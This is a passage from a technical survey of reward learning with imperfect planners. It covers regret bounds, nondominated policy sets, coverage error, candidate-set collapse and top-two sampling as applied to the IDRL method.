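λ·(best reward) − (reward of the choice) ≤ Σⱼ cⱼ · (loss on sub-problem j),

where the cⱼ are fixed constants and everything uses the true means. So if the oracle received the true means, every loss on the right would be zero and the choice would meet its target. The condition also has a part about feedback: an error in the estimated means can affect a sub-problem only through arms that the final choice lets the learner observe. This rules out a repeat of the three-arm problem, where an arm that the learner never sees keeps affecting the choice.

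One of Perrault's examples is vertex cover. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end, and the costs are unknown. Finding the cheapest set is hard. An easier version allows half a camera at a junction, as long as the two ends of each road add up to at least one. The program can solve this version exactly, then round every half up to a whole camera, which at most doubles the cost. The city learns the cost of each junction it equips, and only those junctions contribute to the cost of the half-camera solution. The condition also covers the greedy oracle in the advertising problem and standard approximations for cutting a graph in two and for the travelling salesman problem.

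This doesn't contradict the slower rate that Kong and colleagues proved, because Perrault returns to approximation regret, which can be a very weak standard. For the greedy oracle, λ is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the target in the example with four pages is about 0.61 users. Every pair of pages reaches at least 0.80, so the learner could pick pairs at random forever and have no approximation regret.

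Many planners used in reward learning also fail to meet the condition. Soft Actor-Critic, augmented random search and L-BFGS-B all improve a policy step by step and don't solve any part of the planning problem exactly, so Perrault's theorem doesn't apply to them. The lattice planner that Wilde and colleagues used, by contrast, is exact for a smaller set of policies, and it loses only the improvement that a path off the lattice would have given.

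### Errors that shrink

The three-arm problem also shows how accurate an oracle would have to be. We keep the same rule, raise λ, and restart from the point where the learner knows arms 2 and 3 but has never played arm 1.

| λ | Chance of trying arm 1 in a round, at the start | Where the learner ends up | Long-run loss per round against arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | Mostly arm 3 | 0.185 |
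| 0.85 | 3.5% | Arm 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 13.7% | Arm 1 | 0 |

When λ is above 0.82, the oracle sometimes returns arm 1, so the learner can learn that arm's value. When λ is above 0.82/0.9, or about 0.91, the oracle also picks arm 1 after the learner has learned its value. An oracle that gets steadily more accurate would eventually pass both thresholds, without anyone needing to know them in advance.

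Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, prove something similar for planning over many steps. Their learner knows the cost of each action but not the transition probabilities. At the start of each episode it samples a set of probabilities from the posterior, plans for them, and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends. Suppose that in episode k each action of the policy is within εₖ of the best available, when scored by its immediate cost plus the optimal future cost under the sampled model. If the episode lasts Tₖ steps, planning error adds at most

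E[ Σₖ Tₖ·εₖ ]

to the bound on expected regret. With a fixed tolerance ε, this is εT, a loss that never goes away. With εₖ = 1/(k + 1) it stays small, for a simple reason. An episode can be at most one step longer than the one before it, so episode k lasts at most k + 1 steps and each term in the sum is at most 1. The sum is then no larger than the number of episodes, which is at most √(2SAT log T) for S states and A actions.

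Recent work on Bayesian optimisation reaches the same conclusion. In Bayesian optimisation, the learner chooses where to evaluate an unknown function by maximising another function, called the acquisition function. *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (Kim, Liu and Chen, 2025) defines the solver's accuracy in round t as ηₜ, the fraction of the maximum it is guaranteed to reach, and the total shortfall over T rounds as M = Σ(1 − ηₜ). For Thompson sampling, inaccuracy adds a term of order M√(γ log T) to the regret bound, where γ measures how much T observations can reveal about the unknown function. If accuracy stays at 80%, the total shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 2,000. If the shortfall in round t is 1/√t, the total is about 200, and the average shortfall per round goes to zero as T grows.

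Unlike the usual Thompson sampling, this version draws from a posterior with extra spread, and it adds more spread when the solver is less accurate. The wider spread makes high draws more common, which is a little like the optimism of UCB.

A crude random search meets their requirement. In round t it tries t random points and keeps the best, so the search gets denser each round. In experiments with a UCB rule on six test functions, a version with 100t points had regret comparable to that of L-BFGS-B and other standard optimisers, and sometimes lower. The theoretical guarantee is weaker in high dimensions. With d variables, the search adds a term of order T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors, to the bound on total regret after T rounds. For IDRL's driving policies, which have ten variables, this term's contribution to the bound on average regret falls by only about a fifth for every tenfold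 increase in rounds.

These results are upper bounds, so a fixed error doesn't have to cause lasting regret. For instance, a planner's errors may be too small to change which policy it returns. In the three-arm problem, however, a fixed error does cause lasting regret.

IDRL's planners probably have some errors that shrink over time and some that longer training alone won't fix. Its Soft Actor-Critic candidates keep training from one update to the next, and the sampled rewards change less as the posterior settles, so errors from unfinished training could well shrink. Errors caused by the entropy bonus or a restricted form of policy will remain even with longer training.

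### From playing arms to asking questions

The linear-regret theorem doesn't apply to a loop like IDRL's. A bandit learner finds out about an arm only by playing it, whereas a reward learner can ask a person about a state that none of its policies visits. The reward learner also isn't penalized for a bad policy partway through learning.

An approximate planner can still keep IDRL from learning about a policy that might be optimal. Suppose each of the three arms is a policy that collects one item. Earlier answers have settled the rewards of items 2 and 3 at almost exactly 0.82 and 0.7, but the reward of item 1 could still be anything from 0 to 1. With the three-arm oracle as its planner, IDRL's only candidates are policies 2 and 3. If beliefs about the items are independent, asking about item 1 does not help IDRL distinguish between these candidates. An exact planner would have returned policy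 1 in 18% of draws.

The danger is smaller when beliefs are fresh, because the oracle returns policy 1 in about 21% of draws and a list of five candidates includes it about 70% of the time.

What the learner finally delivers depends on its questions and on the planner that it uses for the last step:

| | Final plan from the three-arm oracle | Final plan from an exact planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learner never asks about item 1 | Policy 3, regret 0.20 | Policy 2, regret 0.08 |
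| Learner knows that item 1 is worth 0.9 | Policy 2, regret 0.08 | Policy 1, regret 0 |

Asking about item 1 helps even with the bad oracle, and a better final planner helps even without the question, but removing the regret requires both. A rule that picks one question in ten at random from the whole pool would be enough to get the question asked, provided the pool contains it. If the learner builds its pool from states that its current candidates visit, it has the same problem as the bandit learner, which observes only what it plays.

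Shared features can also help. Wen and colleagues assume that the value of each item is a linear function of a few known features, so observing one item gives information about others. With an exact oracle, this gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of items. In a reward model with the same structure, answers about states on the planned routes also inform the learner about states elsewhere. If the rewards of items 1 and 2 were normal with a correlation of 0.8, learning item 2 exactly would remove 64% of the variance of item 1. The problem could persist because the other 36% would remain. This analysis assumes that the features are right and doesn't address errors in the posterior itself.

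### What remains to be proved for IDRL

Part of the theory that IDRL needs is easy to write down. Let r be the true reward vector and r̄ its posterior mean. Let f* be the visitation vector of the truly optimal policy and f̂ that of the policy delivered. If the final planner run loses at most ε under r̄, then

regret = (f* − f̂) · r ≤ ε + (f* − f̂) · (r − r̄).

The error ε comes from the planner, so answers to the learner's queries don't reduce it. The other term is the learner's remaining error about the reward, counted only in states that the best policy and the delivered policy visit at different rates. A learner that kept asking about every state in turn would drive that term to zero however poor its planner was, provided that its reward model could represent the true reward. IDRL asks fewer questions because it asks only about differences between candidate policies, but the best policy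 may never have been a candidate, in which case some of this error may remain.

A guarantee for IDRL would require proving that this term still goes to zero, or identifying the planners for which it does. None of the theorems above does this. The bandit results assume that the learner observes what it plays, and the result of Ouyang and colleagues concerns unknown transitions, with costs known from the start. These results suggest that a shrinking planner error is a sensible assumption, but they don't establish how fast it would have to shrink with each answer from a person. They also don't cover IDRL's rule of picking the pair of candidates with the most uncertain difference.

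Even a proof of that kind might be of little practical use if it held only in the long run. Bandit rates describe what happens over thousands or millions of rounds, but a person may answer only a few dozen questions. With so few, a more useful result would bound the chance that the learner never asks about a reward that separates the best policy from the one it delivers.

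## Building a candidate set that contains the best policy

Lindner and colleagues justify IDRL's choice of questions by assuming that the candidate set contains an optimal policy. Under that assumption, a learner can identify the best policy from all the differences in return between its candidates. Otherwise, it can identify only the best candidate, and its calculations don't show whether the assumption holds.

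### A fourth item

We can add an item D to the three-item problem, with a reward that has mean 0.5 and variance 4 and is independent of the other rewards. Reaching D takes a precise sequence of moves that the planner never finds. Whenever D is best under a sampled reward function, the planner returns the policy for one of the other items, so the candidate set is usually still {A, B}.

D is the best item in about 32% of sampled reward functions, so an exact planner would put it on a list of five 86% of the time. An answer about D shifts its mean by an amount with standard deviation √3.2, or about 1.79, and the mean needs to rise by only 0.5 to exceed A's. Asking about D first would therefore be worth about 0.49, compared with 0.19 for asking about A or B. But IDRL computes zero information gain for a question about D, because D's reward doesn't affect the difference between A and B.

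Suppose the learner keeps asking about A and B until it knows that they are worth exactly 1.0 and 0.8. The difference has no variance left, and a stopping rule based on that variance would end the questioning. But D still has a 40% chance of beating A, and the expected gain from learning D's reward before choosing is

E[max(D, 1.0)] − 1.0 = 0.57.

The learner delivers A and leaves this 0.57 of expected return unexamined. Cross-scoring finds nothing wrong, because no stored policy collects D.

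These figures assume that the learner could collect D once it knew D was good. If the final planner also never finds D, an answer about D is useless until the learner gets a policy for D from another source. Adding that policy to the candidate list would make IDRL ask about D next, because the difference between A and D has a starting variance of 5, compared with 2 for A and B.

A formal guarantee about the candidate set can leave the same gap. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) keeps a policy as long as its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the highest lower confidence bound among its competitors. With high probability, the set contains the optimal policies at every point in time, but they are optimal only within the class that the method starts from. If no policy in that class collects D, the guarantee can hold for a set that contains only A.

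### How many samples to draw

Even a planner that can find the best policy may not produce it in a few draws from the posterior. If one draw, followed by planning, produces a particular policy with probability p, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Probability p of the policy | Chance that five draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 17% | 9 |
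| 0.10 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.03 | 86% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 299 |

If each draw has a small probability p of success, the number of draws needed is close to (1/p)·ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance that every draw misses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a count of the same form for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Planner failures reduce p. If 30% of runs fail, a policy that is best for 10% of reward functions appears in only 7% of draws, and the number of draws needed rises from 29 to 42. If the planner never finds a policy, p is zero for that policy and no number of draws is enough.

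Redrawing the list for each question makes the learner much more likely to see the policy at least once. At a fixed p of 0.1, twenty fresh lists of five amount to 100 draws, and the chance that all of them miss the policy is about 3 in 100,000. On average, the policy appears on about eight of the twenty lists, so the learner has several chances to ask about it. Drawing one list and keeping it for all twenty questions saves 95 planner runs but leaves a 59% chance that the list lacks the policy.

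In practice, p changes as answers come in. With an exact planner, learning the values of A and B would raise D's probability from 0.32 to 0.40, so a new list of five would miss D only 8% of the time. If the list were instead fixed at the start and lacked D, it would still lack D after those answers.

The learner doesn't know p, but it can estimate the chance that its list is missing the optimal policy. If the posterior is right, the true reward function behaves like one more draw from it, so this chance is roughly the share of draws whose policy has come up only once (the Good–Turing estimate). If six of 30 draws produced a policy that appeared only once, the estimate is 20%. If five draws produced five different policies, the estimate is 100%, and the learner has no evidence that its list is complete. The estimate ignores policies that the planner can't find. It also works poorly with continuous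 controls, where two runs almost never return the same policy. In that case, it makes more sense to estimate how much return the learner loses by choosing only from the list.

### Listing every policy that could be optimal

For small problems, a learner can compute every policy that might be best instead of relying on random draws. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaces the posterior with a set of reward functions that are still possible, bounded by linear constraints. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in that set.

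Suppose a single number w between 0 and 1 describes a person's taste. A north route returns w, a south route returns 1 − w, and a middle route always returns 0.6. South is best when w is below 0.4, middle between 0.4 and 0.6, and north above 0.6, so all three are nondominated. A fourth route that always returned 0.5 would be dominated by the middle one. Plotted against w, each route's return is a straight line, and the highest return at each w forms a curve made of straight pieces that bends upward. With more reward parameters, the lines become planes and the curve becomes a surface made of flat pieces that also bends upward.

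Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with a list of one nondominated policy. It then changes each policy on the list by taking a different first action in one state and following the old policy from then on. For each change, it uses a linear program to search for a possible reward function under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If there is one, the planner finds an optimal policy for that reward function, and the algorithm adds it to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that, with an exact planner, at least one such change exists whenever the list is incomplete, so the list is complete when the search finds none.

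They ran it on 20 random problems with 64 states for each number of reward parameters.

| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The counts varied widely between problems, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages from dimension 4 upward. The number of states had much less effect. When the reward depended on only two attributes of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average from about 3 policies to 11.

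*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) speeds up the search by computing the region of reward functions for which each policy is optimal. The algorithm steps across each boundary of the region, plans for a reward function on the other side, and repeats from the policy it finds. Its running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies, whereas the linear programs in πWitness get larger with every policy added.

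The number of nondominated policies can still be very large. With 64 states and only four reward dimensions, Oh and Kim found an average of 10,697, about a thousand times as many as Regan and Boutilier found with four dimensions. Part of the gap may come from how Regan and Boutilier count dimensions. Each of their binary attributes has two reward parameters, one for each value, but only the difference between the two affects which policy is best, so their four dimensions are effectively two. The dimension of a reward model is therefore a poor guide to how many policies it can make optimal.

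### How much a shorter list can lose

A learner with 10,000 possible optima can't compare them all, and many of them may be nearly interchangeable. Coverage error measures what it loses by choosing only from a list L:

ε = max over possible r of [ best return under r − best return under r from L ].

Regan and Boutilier call coverage error "V-error". In the three-route example, the list {north, south} has a coverage error of 0.1, because at w = 0.5 the middle route returns 0.6 and the other two return 0.5.

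Their bounds on the effect of this error concern minimax regret. The maximum regret of a policy is its regret under the worst possible reward function, and minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. Computing it requires comparing a policy with its strongest rivals, which are always nondominated. If L omits some of those rivals, then

- the computed minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and
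- the maximum regret of the chosen policy exceeds the true minimax regret by at most 2ε.

The problem that includes item D shows both effects. Suppose A and B are worth exactly 1.0 and 0.8, and D can be worth anything within two standard deviations of its mean, from −3.5 to 4.5. Within the same limits, C can't beat A. The list {A, B} has a coverage error of 3.5, which occurs when D is worth 4.5. A learner that considers only these two policies would choose A and compute a minimax regret of zero. The true minimax regret is 1.97, achieved by collecting D with probability 0.44 and A otherwise. Always collecting A has a maximum regret of 3.5, which is 1.53 higher.

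The second bound, 2ε, can be tightened to ε when the learner can choose from all policies, not just those on the list. Computing a policy's maximum regret against only the listed rivals never overstates it and understates it by at most ε. The chosen policy minimises this computed regret, so its true maximum regret is at most ε above the minimum. The 2ε bound also covers a learner that can only mix policies from the list.

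The average loss over the posterior is more informative than the worst case for a learner like IDRL, which doesn't minimise the worst case. Under a normal posterior, the worst case also has no limit, because every reward has some small probability of being enormous. With A and B known, the average loss is the 0.57 from before, while the largest loss within two standard deviations is 3.5.

Small lists can do well even by the stricter measure. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with six reward dimensions, πWitness first explored changes to the policies that had improved the list most. The error in minimax regret fell below 2% after about 300 policies on problems with 128 states and about 500 policies on problems with 256 states. Oh and Kim's approximate method follows random straight lines through the space of reward functions and collects the policies along them. On the problems with an average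 of 10,697 nondominated policies, it got within 5% of the true minimax regret in 26 seconds with 730 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds but needed only 72 policies. The slower search could be the better choice for a learner that compares every pair of candidates before each question, since 72 policies make about 2,600 pairs and 730 make about 266,000.

### The nondominated region vertex algorithm

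Regan and Boutilier could measure the error in those tests only because they had also computed the exact answer. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) describes an algorithm that computes a bound on coverage error as it builds the list of candidate policies.

The algorithm divides the possible reward functions into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within one region, the list's best return is a straight line or a flat plane, while the true optimum bends upward. The gap between them therefore also bends upward, and a function of that shape is largest at a corner. So the algorithm needs to check only the corners:

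1. Find the corners of every region.
2. Run the planner on the reward function at each corner, and subtract the best return on the list from the planner's result.
3. If the largest gap is below a chosen threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the policy with the largest gap, and return to step 1.

In the three-route example, suppose the list starts with south, which is best at w = 0. At the other corner, w = 1, the planner returns north, with a gap of 1. Adding north creates a new corner at w = 0.5, where the two lines cross, and the planner returns the middle route there, with a gap of 0.1. A learner with a threshold of 0.2 would stop, while one with a threshold of 0.05 would add the middle route. Adding it creates corners at 0.4 and 0.6, where the gap is zero, so the list is complete after five planner runs.

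With an exact planner, the final list's coverage error is at most the threshold. On random problems with 128 states, the error fell to well under 1% of an empty list's error after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage narrowed as the reward dimension grew.

An approximate planner weakens the guarantee by at most η if each run is known to return a policy within η of optimal. The true gap at a corner is then at most η larger than the computed gap, so the coverage error is at most the threshold plus η. An undetected planner failure is more serious. If the planner returned north instead of the middle route at w = 0.5, the computed gap would be zero and the search would end with a true error of 0.1. In the four-item problem, a planner that never finds D would miss it at every corner.

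Da Silva and Costa (2011), in *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, suggest but don't test that approximate planning does little harm early in a search for nondominated policies. Their algorithm, πHull, describes each policy by its expected discounted total of each reward feature. When the feature weights can take any values, the nondominated policies are the corners of the convex hull of these totals. πHull starts with a small hull inside the full one and searches outward from its faces. At first the new policies lie far beyond the current faces, so a small planner error should make little difference. With an exact planner, they found that a few policies were enough for good minimax-regret decisions on problems with 50 states and 5 or 10 features.

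The number of features limits all these geometric methods. If each of d reward parameters has a lower and an upper bound, the possible rewards form a box with 2^d corners. IDRL's gridworld has ten types of object, each with its own reward, which gives 1,024 corners before the first division into regions. The reward in its corridor tasks has 39 features, which gives about 550 billion corners.

A more recent relative of the vertex algorithm can work with learned policies. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) starts from the extreme weightings of the features, then repeatedly picks the weighting with the highest priority and trains a policy for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also combines the stored policies by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest predicted return under any of them. The combined policy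 can outperform every stored policy without another training run. This could suit IDRL, whose planner runs take most of the time, but the combined policy needs its own visitation vector before IDRL can compare it with the others.

### What a sample of reward functions guarantees

Random draws are not guaranteed to include the corners, but a simple bound relates their coverage error to the distance between reward functions. Let r be any reward function, and let rᵢ be the sampled one closest to it. Suppose the two differ by at most δ in every state, and the planner produced policy πᵢ for rᵢ with planner error at most η.

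Discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the reward by at most δ in each state changes the return of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). Write f* for the visitation vector of the optimal policy under r, and fᵢ for that of πᵢ. Then

f* · r ≤ f* · rᵢ + δ/(1 − γ) ≤ fᵢ · rᵢ + η + δ/(1 − γ) ≤ fᵢ · r + η + 2δ/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps switch between the two reward functions, and the middle step uses the limit on planner error. The coverage error at r is therefore at most

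η + 2δ/(1 − γ).

If δ is the largest such distance across all possible reward functions, the bound holds for the whole set. More samples can reduce the second term, but only a better planner can reduce the first.

The bound is usually far too loose to determine how many samples to draw. With γ = 0.9, its second term is 20δ, so keeping that term below 1 requires a sampled reward function within 0.05 of every possible one. In the gridworld, where each of the ten object types has a reward between −1 and 1, a regular grid that fine would have 20^10 points, or about ten trillion.

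Replacing 2/(1 − γ) with the total difference between the two visitation vectors, Σ |f*(s) − fᵢ(s)|, gives a tighter bound. Two routes that differ only in which state they visit at step 3 have a total difference of 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.5, instead of 20. A distant reward function may also have the same optimal policy, in which case an exact planner loses nothing.

Guarantees that cover a larger class of problems need even longer lists. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) constructs a set that contains a near-optimal policy for every problem that is linear in a given set of features, whatever its rewards and transitions. For d features, H steps and a permitted loss of e, the construction uses at most (1 + 8H²√d/e)^d weight vectors. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is about 10^16 for five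 features, ten steps and a permitted loss of 1. The set is therefore useful for proofs but too large to serve as a list of candidates.

A more practical approach is to test the list directly. The learner can draw, say, ten extra reward functions, plan for each, and record how far the new policy beats the best one on the list under that reward function. The average margin estimates the average loss from using the list, apart from any planner error. If none of the ten new policies beats the list, the learner can be 95% confident that its planner would improve on the list for no more than about 26% of reward functions. Ten extra planner runs are a lot of computation for a list of five, but the learner can add the new policies to the list.

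### Choosing a few policies without listing them all

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, search directly for a small set of policies that work well together. In their setting, a robot can ask its operator one question with k possible answers, and the operator always answers correctly. They show that asking which of k policies the operator prefers can be as valuable as any other question with k answers. The remaining problem is to choose the k policies. They score a set q by its expected best return,

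Σ P(r) · max over π in q of the return of π under r,

where the sum runs over a finite list of possible reward functions.

Their method starts with the best policy for the mean reward. It then adds the policy with the largest average lead over the current set, counting a loss as zero, and repeats until it has k policies. In the four-item problem, it would start with A and then add D, whose average lead over A is 0.66, compared with 0.47 for B.

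The method finds each new policy by solving an optimisation problem rather than scoring every policy in turn. The unknowns include the expected visits to each state and action, as in ordinary linear programming for planning. Each reward function also has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the new policy beats the current set under that reward. The solver searches over these variables and the policy together. Each policy it finds is optimal for the mean of some subset of the reward functions. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of reward functions, but only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

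The greedy set achieves at least a fraction

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the score of the best possible set of k policies. This is 75% for two policies and falls towards 63% as k increases. The bound is weaker than it may look, because it applies to total return and not to the improvement from asking. In the four-item problem, the best pair is {A, D}, with a score of 1.66. The pair {A, B} scores 1.47, or 88% of that, so it would satisfy the bound without including D. D joins the set because of the greedy rule itself.

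Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 30 grid, in which a robot moves north and collects rocks that the operator may or may not want. With ten possible reward functions and two policies to choose, the greedy pair was close to the optimal pair in value and took much less time to find. They also compared the greedy pair with the best of a set of random pairs, in which each policy was optimal for the mean of a random subset of the reward functions. The greedy pair always beat the best of ten random pairs, and it beat the best of 50 when one reward function gave its rocks a value of 5 and all the others a value of 1. Random sampling rarely produced the policy that collected those few valuable rocks, while the solver searched for it directly.

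This suggests a way to build IDRL's list when the transition probabilities are known. The learner could draw ten or more reward functions from the posterior and let the solver pick the few policies that cover them best. In the four-item problem, there is about a 98% chance that D is best in at least one of ten draws. The solver doesn't depend on the planner that fails to reach D, so it could find the policy that collects D. The list could still miss a policy that is best only under reward functions outside the sample. For problems with many reward functions, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying policy gradient methods, which improve a policy step by step, instead of the exact solver. These methods could again miss a policy that is hard to find.

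Whole policies are hard for a person to compare, so Zhang and colleagues have the robot ask about short stretches of behaviour instead. The robot selects the question whose answer would leave the least uncertainty about which policy in the chosen set the operator would have picked. With two options per question, this approach beat two earlier methods for choosing stretches of behaviour, but its advantage shrank as the number of options grew. Zhang and colleagues designed the approach for a single question. They note that when the robot can ask several, ruling out about half of the remaining reward functions with each question becomes a good strategy as the number of questions approaches log₂ of the number of reward functions.

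## Keeping the candidate set from collapsing too early

Refreshing the candidate set can remove the best policy. Some shrinkage is good, because a learner that knows what the person wants needs to consider only one policy. But the set can also shrink to one policy while a better one is still plausible, and IDRL's calculations look the same in both cases.

### Five copies of one policy

Suppose one policy is best with posterior probability 0.9. Five posterior draws, each followed by exact planning, all return that policy with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the learner holds five copies of the same policy, so the difference v between any two visitation vectors is zero, and the difference in return has no variance for an answer to remove. Every question in the pool scores zero, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and code often picks whichever comes first.

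| Probability of the leading policy | Three draws all return it | Five draws | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

How much this matters depends on what the missing policy could gain. Suppose the learner knows that item A is worth 1.0, and its only rival, D, has a 10% chance of being worth more. If D's reward has mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.1, learning it exactly before choosing would raise the expected return by only about 0.005. The answers have then settled the choice for practical purposes, so the collapse is warranted. If D's reward has mean −1.56 and standard deviation 2, the list is just as likely to collapse, but the gain would be 0.095, about twenty times as much. The collapse is premature in this case because D beats A by an average of 0.95 when it does win.

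A collapse is temporary if the learner redraws its list after every question. If the arbitrary questions reveal nothing about D, the learner wastes 1.4 questions on average before D appears, or about 19 when the leading policy has probability 0.99. The collapse is permanent if the learner keeps its first list or stops once the candidates no longer differ. Lindner and colleagues allow IDRL to stop after a fixed number of questions or when it meets a convergence criterion. A criterion based only on the variance between candidates would end the questioning at the first collapse.

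Near-duplicate policies are harder to notice than exact duplicates. Two separately trained policies rarely have identical visitation vectors, and rollout noise inflates the variance between them. The learner then queries whichever states the noise happened to separate, although the query appears justified.

### Causes of collapse

Too few draws can cause the candidate set to collapse even when everything else works. If each draw has a 0.9 probability of returning the same policy, doubling the number of draws from five to ten reduces the risk of collapse from 59% to 35%. At a probability of 0.99, doubling hardly helps.

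An overconfident posterior makes the draws too similar. In the example with A and D, halving the standard deviation of D's reward reduces D's chance of winning a draw from 10% to 0.5% and raises the chance that five draws all return A from 59% to 97%.

IDRL's neural version could be overconfident in this way. Its reward network converts each situation into a list of features, and the last layer weights those features to give a reward. Lindner and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, to the last layer only, so the posterior includes no uncertainty about the learned features. If the network gives two situations the same features, every draw of the weights gives them the same reward, even if the person has never said anything about one of them.

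Training can also cause a collapse. The neural version continues training its three candidates from their earlier weights. Once two candidates have settled into the same behaviour, both start the next update from it, and a modest change in the reward may not change what either one does. A planner can also return one behaviour, such as the standing still that Mania and colleagues observed, for very different rewards. More draws don't help in that case.

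The learner can tell these causes apart if it keeps its sampled reward functions. If they rank different stored policies highest but the planner returned the same one each time, the planner is the cause. If retraining from scratch produces distinct policies, the cause is the continued training. If a thousand draws all rank the same stored policy highest, the posterior is narrow, and the learner needs to check whether that narrowness is justified.

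### Small errors in the posterior

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) show in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* how a narrow posterior can keep an error from being corrected. Their example is a two-armed bandit with true means of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. The prior reverses that order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9, and has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each arm. One learner samples from the exact posterior, and another samples from a version with 0.3 times the standard deviation.

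Both versions of the learner soon learn that arm 2 is worth about 0.5. After that, an exact draw still puts arm 1 ahead 21% of the time, so the exact version tries arm 1 and corrects its prior. A narrowed draw puts arm 1 ahead only 0.4% of the time. In 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, the narrowed version mostly played arm 2 and had higher regret than the exact version.

A posterior can cause this problem while looking accurate by a standard measure. Suppose the best arm has a 10% chance of being best under the true posterior Π, and an approximation Q removes that 10% entirely and rescales the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to Π, which variational inference tries to minimise, is

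KL(Q, Π) = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105.

If the removed share is 1%, the divergence is only 0.01, yet a learner that samples from Q never plays the best arm. Phan and colleagues prove that this can go on forever when the value of the arm it does play is independent of the gap between the arms. Observations of that arm then give no information about which arm is better, so the removed share stays the same in the true posterior, the approximation keeps removing it, and the measured error never grows. The reverse divergence, KL(Π, Q), would be infinite here because Q assigns zero probability to something that Π allows.

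Occasional random choices correct this kind of error. In round t, the learner picks an arm at random with probability pₜ, where pₜ approaches zero but the sum of the pₜ is infinite. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the approximation error is large. With pₜ = 1/t, about four of the first 40 choices are random. IDRL could ask its random questions at this falling rate instead of at a fixed rate of one in ten.

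A posterior that is too wide also increased regret in their example, and they prove that exploration can't remove every error that makes a learner explore too much. That result is less worrying for IDRL, which isn't penalized for trying a poor policy during learning. A learner with a wide posterior wastes questions on implausible policies, but a narrow posterior can prevent it from asking the question it needs.

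### Redrawing until a different policy wins

Ordinary Thompson sampling has a related weakness when the aim is to find the best option. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) notes that it measures the apparent winner almost every time, so it needs a huge number of measurements to rule out the alternatives. Russo's top-two version draws a leader from the posterior. It then redraws until a different option wins, and tosses a coin to decide whether to measure the leader or this challenger.

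Russo proves that the total posterior probability of the wrong options falls exponentially. With the best coin bias, no other rule for allocating measurements has a better exponent, and a fair coin gives at least half of it. IDRL could take the leader and challenger as its pair and ask about the difference between them, but the proof covers only direct measurements of the options.

Redraws take little compute for a bandit, but IDRL has to run the planner for each one. Finding a challenger takes ten draws on average if the leader has probability 0.9, and 100 if it has probability 0.99. Because this number rises as the choice becomes more settled, the learner needs a limit. With a limit of 30 draws, it fails to find a challenger 4% of the time when the leader's probability is 0.9, and 74% of the time when it is 0.99.

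An unreliable planner makes redrawing worse, because a failed run also counts as a different winner. Suppose 30% of runs fail and return some poor policy. When the leader has probability 0.9, only 7% of draws produce a genuine challenger, so about 81% of accepted challengers come from failed runs. At 0.99, about 98% do. The learner should therefore accept a challenger only if it beats the leader under the reward function that produced it. With that check, finding a genuine challenger takes about 14 runs on average at 0.9 and 143 at 0.99.

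Three changes reduce the cost:

- The leader doesn't have to come from a draw. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, prove that top-two methods for bandits can instead use the arm with the best average so far. For IDRL, the equivalent is the policy for the mean reward, which the neural version already trains.
- The learner can score its stored policies under each new draw before planning. If one of them beats the leader, it can serve as the challenger without a planner run.
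- The learner can draw from a deliberately widened posterior. Doubling the standard deviations in the example with A and D raises D's chance of winning a draw from 10% to 26%, so finding it takes about four runs instead of ten. If D's chance were 1%, it would rise to 12%, and the search would take about eight runs instead of 100.

The widened draws should be used only to propose policies. The learner can then use the original posterior to compute how often each proposed policy is best and by how much. When many rewards are uncertain, widening also produces many irrelevant policies, so the saving will often be smaller than in this example. Widening can't recover a reward difference to which the posterior assigns zero variance.

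### Removing a policy only on evidence

A policy can be absent from five draws by chance, so its absence is a poor reason to stop considering it. In *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) present RAGE, an algorithm that removes options based on estimated gaps in value. In a transductive linear bandit, the learner looks for the best item on one list by measuring items on another, and the same hidden weights determine the values on both. The paper proves that the number of measurements RAGE needs is within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible.

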